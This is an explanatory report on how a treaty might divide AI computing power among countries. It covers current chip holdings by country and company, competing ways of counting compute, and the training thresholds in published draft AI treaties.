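# Dividing AI Computing Power Among Countries: National Quotas and Transition Rules for Large Holders

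## What a national compute quota is and who holds AI chips today

A national compute quota is a ceiling on the computing power that one country may hold or use for artificial intelligence. It presupposes an agreement among governments to limit the world's total and divide it among themselves, and no such agreement exists. Settling each country's share would be awkward because present holdings are so uneven. The United States has received roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and five American companies own a similar share of the total.

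### Compute and its units

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from AI chips, processors designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Leading chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and companies install them by the hundred thousand.

Computing work is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. The highest estimate that Our World in Data reports for any model is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Larger runs may exist, because about half of the notable models in the underlying database have no estimate, and many of those are recent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that Colossus,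 the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, had 200,000 chips with a combined theoretical speed of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. At that speed, the GPT-6 Astra run would take about 54 days. It would take longer in practice, because real runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum.

AI chips differ so much in speed that a simple count is misleading. *AI Chip Owners*, a public database from the research group Epoch AI, therefore converts chip counts into H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

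The conversion measures little besides arithmetic speed. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one recent year, while its compute by the usual measure grew 2.6-fold. Before dividing anything, negotiators would have to agree on a unit and on which country is responsible for a given chip.

### Why governments can ration chips

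AI development also needs data, algorithms and skilled people. Data and algorithms are hard to ration because anyone who has a copy can make another, and the original owner loses nothing. A chip can be in only one place. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, build their case for governing compute on this contrast and name four properties that help:

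- Large installations are detectable. They need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity; Colossus drew about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households.
- Chips are excludable, meaning that a seller or a government can physically keep them from someone.
- Computing power is quantifiable, so parties can report it and inspectors can check the reports.
- A handful of firms dominate several steps of production, including chip design, fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

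The evidence for the last property is strong. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute. A country that lost access to these suppliers could not replace them quickly. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) says chip production is limiting the whole AI buildout because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. China's Huawei has state backing and a large home market, yet Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts its 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power.

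Excludability looks weaker in practice. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of them into the country in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The width of that range also casts doubt on quantifiability, because chips are easy to count only when their owners cooperate.

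Sastry and colleagues acknowledge a deeper limitation, which is that compute is only an input. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same FLOP, and some specialised models may be dangerous while needing little compute. A quota on chips would therefore restrain the largest projects more than small ones that rely on better algorithms or specialised models.

Sastry and colleagues list redistributing AI development across countries and changing the overall pace of progress as separate uses of compute policy, and they disagree among themselves about which uses are desirable. National quotas under a frozen or falling total would combine redistribution with a slower pace, but a government might well want the slower pace and reject the redistribution.

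### Four limits that are easy to confuse

In public debate, people often confuse different kinds of limits on compute. The numbers below are invented for illustration, except for the size of the GPT-6 Astra run.

- A training threshold limits the FLOP that any single training run may use, and it is the same for everyone. Under a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP, a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would be legal in every country and a run twice that size would be legal in none. A country with enough chips could still carry out fifty legal runs a year.
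- A global cap limits the total compute that all countries together may hold or use. If the world holds 20 million H100-equivalents and the cap is 20 million, nobody can add a chip until somebody retires one. The cap does not determine who owns the 20 million.
- A national compute quota assigns part of the global cap, or of new chip supply, to one country. With a 5% share of the same cap, a country may hold 1 million H100-equivalents. If it has 3 million when the rules begin, it must shed 2 million, presumably over a transition period. If it has 200,000, it may acquire 800,000 more.
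- An export restriction is one supplier's decision about its own sales. Suppose Washington licensed 100,000 H100-equivalents a year to some country. That country could still make chips or buy them elsewhere, and the United States would face no limit at home.

Export restrictions are the only one of these that already shapes how much compute countries hold. They differ from quotas because the recipients have not agreed to them and the supplier has not bound itself, even when the supplier sets a number for each country, as the United States did in 2025. American licensing policy for the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip, puts domestic customers first. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, exporters must show that sales to China will not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to customers in the United States.

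The distinction matters for incumbents, the countries and companies that already hold a lot of compute. Neither a training threshold nor a global cap at today's level would require them to give up chips, though the cap would in effect freeze the present distribution unless something else divided the total. Only a national quota can require an incumbent to give up chips because of the country it belongs to.

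### How much compute there is

In January 2026, Epoch AI put the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Stanford HAI gives a total of 17.1 million and says it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. By May, Josh You (2026), in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, put the figure at around 20 million.

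Epoch AI's totals come from chip sales by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and leave out smaller makers. The data in its *AI chip sales* starts in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others. The totals also count chips on delivery, which can be weeks or months before a data centre switches them on. These gaps are probably small compared with the growth rate, since most of the stock is so new.

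Growth has slowed since the surge that followed ChatGPT. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions of computing power grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth may have slowed further, but the effect is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

If the total stock grows 2.6-fold in a year, about 62% of what exists at the end of that year was not there at the start. If negotiators measured reductions from a baseline (the declared holdings at a fixed date), moving that date by twelve months would therefore change the obligations greatly. A fixed allowance would also shrink quickly as a share of the total if the cap were slow to take effect. One million H100-equivalents is 5% of a total stock of 20 million, but less than 2% of the total after another year of growth at this rate.

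### Which countries and companies hold it

The newest national figures come from customs records. Almost all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, a late step in manufacturing, so researchers can track shipments from there. Epoch AI combined these records with estimates of Chinese domestic production and concluded in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The American share is rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the study, puts it at 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. The same report puts China's share at about 18% by number of chips. China's share of compute is lower because it relies on weaker chips, partly as a result of export controls.

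Applied to a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, these shares would give the United States about 14 million, China about 2 million and all other countries together less than 4 million. These rough figures combine two separate estimates, but they show the size of the gap that any quota system would have to deal with.

Earlier work also places most AI computing power in the United States, but China's share is less certain. Pilz and colleagues compiled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers and found that the United States had about 75% of their total performance and China 15% as of March 2025. The dataset covered only 10–20% of world capacity, and coverage varied by company and sector, but they thought the overall distribution was broadly representative. A third estimate, from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's future in AI, uses Epoch AI's ownership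 data for its Chinese figure.

| Source | What it measures | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Compute reaching each country since 2022, from customs and production data | 72% | about 10% | no separate figure |
| Pilz and colleagues | AI supercomputers by location, March 2025; 10–20% of world capacity | about 75% | 15% | marginal |
| Europe 2031 | Current shares; ownership data for China | no current figure | about 5% in H100-equivalents, 11.5% in gigawatts | about 5% |

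China's share is therefore 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on the source. Measuring in gigawatts of electricity raises it, because Chinese chips use more power for the same work. Leaving out smuggled chips, as Epoch AI's ownership data do, lowers it. The median estimate in Epoch AI's smuggling study is 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of all Chinese compute. Smuggling probably does not explain the whole difference, because removing a third from a 10% share would still leave about 7%. Secrecy adds to the uncertainty, and staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) advise treating data on verified Chinese systems as a lower bound. In a treaty that set cuts in proportion to holdings, this threefold difference in estimates for the second-largest holder would be the main point of dispute.

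Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) note in *The Compute Coalition* that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to contain less computing power than a single Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI developer Anthropic. They found no public record of a major operational concentration of AI chips in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

The figures for the rest of the world do not quite match. The American and Chinese shares in the customs study leave 18% for all other countries, or about 13% after subtracting Europe's 5%. Europe 2031 forecasts that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will reach only about 11% by the end of the decade, even counting announced projects of a gigawatt or more in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. Most countries are not named in any of these datasets.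 For them, a quota would be a claim on future chips, since they have almost none to give up.

Ownership is as concentrated as location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, with Google holding the most. This figure is close to the American share in the customs study, but it measures ownership and so includes the companies' data centres abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, and Epoch AI counts it as belonging to those companies. An American quota would in practice limit the property of a few corporations, including some important chips that they rent to others.

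### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Calls to slow development now also come from inside the industry. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) collects expert reactions to commitments that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made in September. Researchers have drafted non-binding treaty texts, but no group of states has agreed on a global cap or on a compute quota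 for any country.

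## What would be counted, and against which country

Who gains from a quota depends on the unit of measurement and on which country the compute is counted toward. Measuring electricity instead of arithmetic roughly doubles China's share of the world total. By one estimate, counting compute toward the user's country, rather than the country where the chips are located, would raise China's share by more than half.

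### Capacity, use, new chips or electricity

A treaty could limit installed capacity, which is the combined speed of the chips a country holds. It could instead limit the total FLOP those chips perform in a year, the new chips that arrive in a year, or the electrical power that data centres supply to their computers.

Electricity is probably the easiest measure to estimate from outside, since satellite images show cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses such images, among other evidence, to put a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives SpaceXAI's site in Memphis about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts. The Chinese site has 18% of the American site's power but only 7% of its computing capacity, because each megawatt supports about 480 H100-equivalents at Horinger and about 1,180 in Memphis. Europe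 2031's two figures for China's national share, 5% and 11.5%, differ by a similar factor.

Which side a power limit favours depends on how the treaty sets the shares. If every country received the same number of megawatts per person, those with efficient American chips would get more than twice as much computing from each megawatt. If shares followed past holdings, China would do better if those holdings were measured in gigawatts, because its inefficient chips would entitle it to a larger allowance, which it could later fill with better ones. Either way, total compute would keep rising under a fixed power cap as owners replaced old chips. The treaty would also have to define "power", because a data centre draws roughly twice as much electricity as its chips alone.

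H100-equivalents avoid these problems but measure only peak arithmetic speed. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with little arithmetic power and a lot of memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s. Those chips count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, though each is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models. The measure may instead overstate Huawei's chips, since it is unclear whether they reach their advertised speed in practice.

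A limit on annual use would let countries keep their hardware. One million H100-equivalents running at full speed for a year would perform about 6 × 10²⁸ 8-bit operations, so a country with that many chips could meet a ceiling of 2 × 10²⁸ by running them at a third of that speed. A country with three million could meet the same ceiling at a ninth of full speed, but could exceed it soon after switching them all on. Large holders would like this rule because they could keep their chips, and their rivals would distrust it for the same reason.

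A quota on new chips changes a country's share of installed capacity only as those chips arrive. Suppose a country holds 14 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents and a treaty gives it 40% of new chips. If the world's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, 32 million chips would arrive in the first year, and the country's share would fall from 70% to about 52% without it giving up any chips. If instead a global cap held the total at 20 million and a tenth of all chips wore out each year, only 2 million new ones would arrive in the first year, and the country's share would fall to 67%. Dividing new supply would therefore even out holdings fairly painlessly during a boom, but slowly under the kind of freeze that a global cap implies.

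### Training models and running them

Many people who want to limit AI worry much more about the development of more capable models than about the everyday running of existing ones, known as inference. If inspectors could separately count the computing power used for each, a treaty could set a tight quota for development and a loose one, or none, for inference.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes accounts of roughly this kind for AI companies. Each company would log its chip-hours as research and development, inference for customers, inference for its own staff, or monitoring, and would estimate how much of its compute sat idle. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for research that makes models more capable and 19% for serving customers. Another 2% serves customers but also produces training data. The rest goes to misuse monitors, other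 research and idle chips.

That 2% is a small example of how hard it is to separate training from inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and then learns from the ones that score well. Generating the answers is inference, but its purpose is training. Dean and Larsen therefore classify work by its purpose rather than by the operation the chip performs, though they concede that a crisp definition is hard to give. Counting this way depends on company records, because the chips look the same from outside whichever job they are doing. The type of chip is only a rough guide. Older chips may be too slow to train large models but still adequate for inference, while the newest chips do both.

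If computing power for frontier AI cannot be separated from computing power for other AI uses, a quota has to cover both. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, roughly a tenth of the world total, and finds that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. Google and Meta, for instance, use large amounts to choose which advertisements and posts people see. A country that had to halve its total could close customer services and leave its most advanced training project untouched. A single quota could therefore do a lot of economic damage without slowing frontier AI development.

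### Charging the country where the chips stand

Territory is the most familiar basis for legal authority, and a host government can send inspectors to a building. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) made the first attempt to map one important part of the world's AI compute by territory. They used the websites and customer interfaces of six large cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) to list every "cloud region", a cluster of linked data centres in one area, as of October 2023. They recorded which of five Nvidia chips customers could rent in each region, and interviewed ten experts from policy, research and the cloud companies.

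They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of those regions, in 30 countries, offered AI chips. China had 27 of them and the United States 22, but the ranking reversed for newer hardware. Eight of the nine regions with the H100, then the most powerful of the five chips, were in the United States and the ninth was in the Netherlands. Lehdonvirta and colleagues sorted the world into groups:

- The "Compute North" hosts chips suited to training. Besides the United States and China it had 15 members, all in the Global North except India.
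- The "Compute South" hosts only older chips, better suited to inference. It had 13 members, including Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia.
- The "Compute Desert" hosts no AI chips from these companies. It included every lower-income and lower-middle-income country on the study's classification, along with some rich ones.

This method could not be used to set a quota, because it counts regions, not chips. A region with a few dozen processors counts the same as one with tens of thousands, which helps explain how China could come out ahead of the United States. The cloud companies treat chip numbers as highly confidential, and none of the interviewees would give any. The census also left out Google's TPUs and private clusters. Still, the experts thought American regions probably had more chips of any given type, so better data would likely widen the gap between the United States and everyone else.

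The map has changed somewhat since then. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that a later census using the same approach found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which could train models. Most countries still had none. The interviews suggest that change is slow because developers can send training work to distant data centres with little loss of performance, so companies have had little reason to spread out their best chips. Distance matters more for inference, since a voice assistant becomes irritating if each reply is delayed by crossing an ocean.

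### Charging the country of the owner

A country that hosts a data centre may have limited say over what happens inside it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) lists 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States by the nationality of their operators. American companies ran 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, which the study uses as a stand-in for computing capacity. Among projects described as serving AI, the American share by value was 56%. Chinese companies ran 5% of the total by value, probably an underestimate because China publishes so little. These figures are rough, since no operator could be identified for 36% of the value, and the data end in 2024.

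Counting computing power by the owner's country instead of by location would raise the American total and lower the totals of many host countries. Using Epoch AI's data, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* attributes about 16 million of 20 million H100-equivalents, or 80%, to the main American cloud companies, compared with the 72% located in the United States.

China's figure should change much less, because most chips that Chinese companies own are probably in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts China's share at 5%, which is lower than the estimates by location. The difference is probably due to its leaving out smuggled chips and smaller Chinese chipmakers, rather than to its counting by owner.

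"Owner" needs a definition too. A technology company may share a data centre with outside investors through a joint venture or pledge it as security for a loan, and a different firm may run the building. *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), a study that builds on the 2024 census, adds the nationality of the company that designed the chips. Quotas based on chip design would count most of the world's compute against the United States, wherever it was located and whoever paid for it.

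A headquarters does not guarantee control either. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, warn that neither a company's headquarters nor the territory where it operates establishes government control by itself. Across the whole AI supply chain, Swiss companies hold nine recorded positions, but only one is on Swiss territory. Vietnam has one through its companies and four on its territory.

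### Charging the country of the user

The company that rents the chips decides which models they train, so a government that fears a rival's AI projects will care most about who uses them. Use is also the hardest to count. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents on its soil and that Chinese companies rent another 1.0 million abroad, for a total of 2.8 million. Counting rented chips toward the user's country would raise China's share from 9% to 14% of a world total of 20 million. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing Chinese AI companies need, gives the same 2.8 million.

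These estimates agree, but their ranges are wide. ChinaTalk puts foreign rental at 0.6 to 1.8 million, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it at 0.67 to 9 million. Added to the 1.8 million inside China, those bounds would give the country 12% to 54% of world compute. The top figure is an upper limit, not a best guess, but the range is still too wide for a treaty to base a quota on. Cloud companies could narrow the range, since they know whom they bill. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American ones what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, but none would say.

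A user can also belong to two countries at once, as when a Chinese company has an office in Singapore. Under American export rules, advanced chips already need a licence if the recipient's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even when the recipient is elsewhere, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how the November 2026 rule on remote access extends this test to cloud customers. For some licences, the US export-control agency, BIS, also asks for a list of remote users who are either in China or have a Chinese parent. This "either/or" test works well for screening customers, but in a quota system it would count the Singapore office's use against both countries.

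### The same dispute over carbon

Climate negotiators have argued about a similar problem for decades. Under the UN climate convention, governments report the greenhouse gases released on their own territory. Critics prefer consumption-based accounting, which adds the emissions from making a country's imports and subtracts those from making its exports. This lowers the total for China, which makes many goods for export, and raises it for the United States and much of Western Europe.

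Supporters of counting consumption argue that the people who use goods should answer for the pollution from making them, and that a rich country should not be able to cut its total by moving factories abroad. Defenders of territorial accounting reply that a government can regulate only the factories inside its borders, and that tracing emissions through world trade takes elaborate models. Territorial accounting remains the official basis, but it has a well-known gap because governments report fuel for international flights and shipping separately from their national totals.

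Renting out a data centre resembles exporting factory goods, and host countries could use the critics' argument almost word for word. But a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever caused it, so the carbon dispute is largely about fairness, whereas compute may be limited entirely because of who uses it. Remote use of a chip leaves no customs record, but tracing it doesn't require a model of world trade, as tracing the carbon in traded goods does, because a single cloud company holds the contract.

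### A data centre in Malaysia under each rule

Suppose an American company owns a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents in Johor, Malaysia, and rents all of it to a Chinese firm. The size is invented, but the arrangement is realistic. ChinaTalk names a Johor cluster involving Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, as the biggest uncertainty in its estimate of foreign rental. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), and some of those projects depend on Chinese demand.

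| Rule | Country charged | Effect on its account |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Malaysia | Takes two-thirds of an imagined quota of 150,000 |
| Owner | United States | Adds less than 1% to about 14 million |
| User | China | Adds about 5% to about 2 million |

The territorial rule is hardest on Malaysia, which would use most of its allowance on computing for a foreign customer while also supplying the land and electricity. Satariano and Wu (2026) report in *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* that the data centres already strain local resources. Malaysia would probably refuse such projects or demand a high price for them. Under the owner rule, one site would barely affect the United States' allowance, but the country would be charged for chips that strengthen its main rival. The company could also escape the charge by selling the building to a Malaysian firm and managing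 it under contract. The user rule charges the country that benefits, but the charge would change with every lease, and the Chinese firm could try to conceal its use by leasing through an intermediary in a third country.

### When states use different rules

If Malaysia counted computing power by territory, the United States by owner and China by user, all three would report the same 100,000 H100-equivalents. Their declarations would total 300,000, so the world could appear to exceed a global cap when it was within it.

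Data centres are more likely to be left out of every quota than counted twice, because each government would prefer a rule that counts them against another country. If a Chinese customer used an American company's chips in Malaysia, Malaysia could say that the chips belong to an American company. The United States could say that they are in Malaysia, and China could say that they are neither in China nor Chinese-owned. Each statement would be true, and the chips would not count against any country's quota. Companies would then have a reason to build more data centres whose location, owner and users are in different countries.

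About 3.6 million H100-equivalents are outside the United States and China. If American companies run 48% of them, as Richardson and colleagues' investment figures suggest, about 1.7 million would count toward the host countries if compute is assigned by territory, but toward the United States if it is assigned by ownership. That is nearly as much compute as China has on its own soil.

Applying one rule everywhere would remove the conflict if the rule defined owners and users precisely enough. A treaty could also count each chip against the host country's quota unless another government agreed in writing to count it against its own, so that every chip counted exactly once. China would have little reason to agree, but Malaysia could then refuse the lease until it did.

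## What proposed AI treaties say about national limits

Researchers have published several draft AI treaties since 2023, and none of the main ones assigns any country a numerical share of the world's compute. Most would set the same training threshold for every country. Some would also restrict chip production or restrict which countries may import chips, without fixing how many each may have. No published draft appears to divide compute by population.

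Two proposals from 2023 use the term "compute cap", but neither divides a world total among countries. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on AI systems that take more than a certain amount of computation to develop. This is a training threshold and does not limit the number of chips in the world. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper, urges the United States and the United Kingdom to immediately adopt a "national compute cap", meaning a limit that a government imposes on AI development at home.

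### How large a training run could be

Miotti's proposal would require every member state to prohibit the development, possession and use of civilian and military AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, and to regulate those above 10²¹ FLOP. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is twenty times Miotti's limit, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw the model but could have kept its chips.

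Miotti expected the threshold to fall as better algorithms made smaller runs more dangerous, and provided for a yearly conference in Geneva to review it. The draft also defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but companies now train models largely with 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. Read literally, the definition would exclude most of the computation the treaty is meant to limit.

Later drafts range from Miotti's number to one a thousand times higher. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for enforcing or verifying AI agreements and found that four of them specify thresholds:

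- *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues
- *Keep the Future Human* by the physicist Anthony Aguirre
- *A Narrow Path*, a later plan by Miotti and colleagues
- the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out in full

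The table adds Miotti's 2023 draft and compares each limit with the estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP that OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra.

| Draft | Largest run allowed | Licensing, regulation or monitoring starts at | Size of the GPT-6 Astra run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | 940 times the limit |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI), 2025 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 940 times the limit |
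| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given | 94 times the limit |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 94% of the limit |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 94% of the limit |

The drafts therefore disagree about whether to cap training runs near the size of today's largest or at the level of several years ago. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would still permit the largest known training run, with 6% to spare, while a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would prohibit new runs of a size that companies had already exceeded by 2023.

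Two of the drafts also limit processing speed. *A Narrow Path* prohibits more than 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, or about 5,000 H100s at their peak 8-bit rate, and Aguirre prohibits more than 10²⁰, or about 50,000. If those limits applied to a whole data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with its 1.1 million H100-equivalents, would be at about 220 times the first limit and 22 times the second. Large holders would have to break up or slow down their biggest sites. They could still keep the same total computing power by spreading it over many smaller sites, so even a strict speed limit would not be a national quota.

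### MIRI's limits and the 16-chip line

MIRI is an American research institute that regards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, as a likely cause of human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. Its draft is meant to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. It sorts new training runs by size:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the agreement would ban them.
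- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the coalition's authorities would have to approve and monitor them.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers would need no approval.

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to post-training, the further training that developers give a model after its main run.

Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce dangerous abilities, and they consider a threshold that is too high far more harmful than one that is too low. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit to train, and gpt-oss-120B about five times, though anyone can already download both. Unlike Miotti's draft, theirs would let people keep using existing models, but nobody could legally repeat those training runs. Because better algorithms would keep making legal models more capable, their draft also restricts some AI research.

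Enforcing the limits on training requires knowing what chips are being used for, so Scher and colleagues would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s fit in two standard servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025. An unmonitored cluster of that size could hardly reach the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take about a year at the chips' peak 8-bit rate, or two years at the 50% utilisation that Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate training costs. But it could pass the lower limit of 10²² FLOP in about a week, so the 16-chip cap does much less to ensure that developers seek approval for medium-sized runs.

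A threshold this low would also be hard to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect only facilities larger than roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, so inspectors looking for much smaller clusters would depend mainly on sales records and informants.

The 16-chip threshold limits how many chips may be kept together without monitoring. It is not a national quota, and a country could have millions of chips in monitored facilities. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, MIRI's is the only one of the eight proposals that would consolidate chips in such facilities, and only MIRI's and that of Al Ramiah and colleagues would cap chip production. A production cap comes closer to limiting the world's total, but it does not determine which countries get the chips that can still be made.

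All members would face the same thresholds, but they would not have equal power to change them. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Other states with significant power or leverage over AI development might join the council later. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council could amend the rules faster. They expect nearly all other states to follow the two powers, either to gain benefits such as access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses or to avoid sanctions. The coalition would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out. A small country would thus have a strong reason to join but no guarantee of a specific amount of compute. The draft comes with a staged plan for reaching these final rules, which also uses thresholds and monitoring.

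### What equal thresholds leave unequal

A training threshold sets the same limit for every state, but states with more chips could complete far more runs within it. If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, the 14 million H100-equivalents in the United States, running at their peak 8-bit rate, could complete more than 800 runs of the maximum size each year, and China's 2 million could complete about 120. A country with 1,000 would need about 16 years to complete one. Real runs take longer, but the ratios between countries would be roughly the same.

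At 10²⁴ FLOP, the same 1,000 chips could complete about 60 maximum-size runs a year. Two hundred chips could finish one in a month and would cost about $6 million at the price Scher and colleagues give. A very low threshold would put the largest legal training run within reach of most governments and quite a few universities, provided they used a monitored facility. This may be why Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among their draft's drawbacks, even though the United States would keep its chips. The higher the threshold, the more a country's ability to train the best legal models depends on its own stock of chips.

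A low threshold would not equalise the amount of AI that each country can run. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage over China in compute at nine to one, somewhat more than the seven to one implied by customs data. Parrack argues that as AI improves, a country with more compute can run more AI researchers in parallel, and more AI workers in the economy and, if needed, the military. Parrack makes this argument to reassure Americans that they can safely slow the development of new models. Chinese negotiators would probably see the same ratio as a reason to demand more than a common threshold.

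The distribution of chips would also matter when countries relaxed the limit. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines an agreement in which China and the NATO countries set a single limit on training compute and raise it in steps. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, after which an organisation founded at the start would specify the conditions for safe development. Each increase would mainly benefit the countries that already had enough chips to use it. The rest would first have to buy more, possibly from suppliers in a rival country.

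Finke would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. The period is short because a rival outside the agreement might acquire enough chips for a training run at the limit, and signatories would need time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. This reasoning assumes that a country has to build before it can catch up. A country that already had the chips, but had kept its training runs under a threshold, could start a larger run as soon as its notice expired, so unequal holdings would cause distrust even while every country obeyed the rule.

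### Who would hold the most powerful compute

Some proposals would concentrate frontier development in a joint institution. *Taking control* assigns the enforcement of a global compute cap to the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks. The original 2023 proposal for MAGIC, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, would let the consortium build advanced AI while banning other developers from doing so. This would give governments reason to shift their arguments from national shares of frontier compute to seats and votes in the consortium.

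The exemption for an international body is hard to reconcile with the usual argument for a cap, because if nobody knows how to build such systems safely, that body doesn't either. Miotti's 2023 treaty text contains no such exemption. Under it, governments would negotiate to create an international agency, which could lift the threshold once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely.

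Belfield proposes a narrower joint project between the United States, its allies and AI companies. It would train frontier models at a few secure sites, gradually absorb the remaining projects and seek agreements with adversaries only later. Belfield's main practical argument is cost. In 2024 it seemed possible that a frontier training run in 2030 would take 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and tens of millions of H100-equivalents, at least as many as the world has now. Few companies or countries could afford that alone. Belfield also considers a shared project more legitimate than one run by a single company or state. Countries outside the alliance would gain little from that legitimacy, since the most powerful compute would still belong to a group that excluded them.

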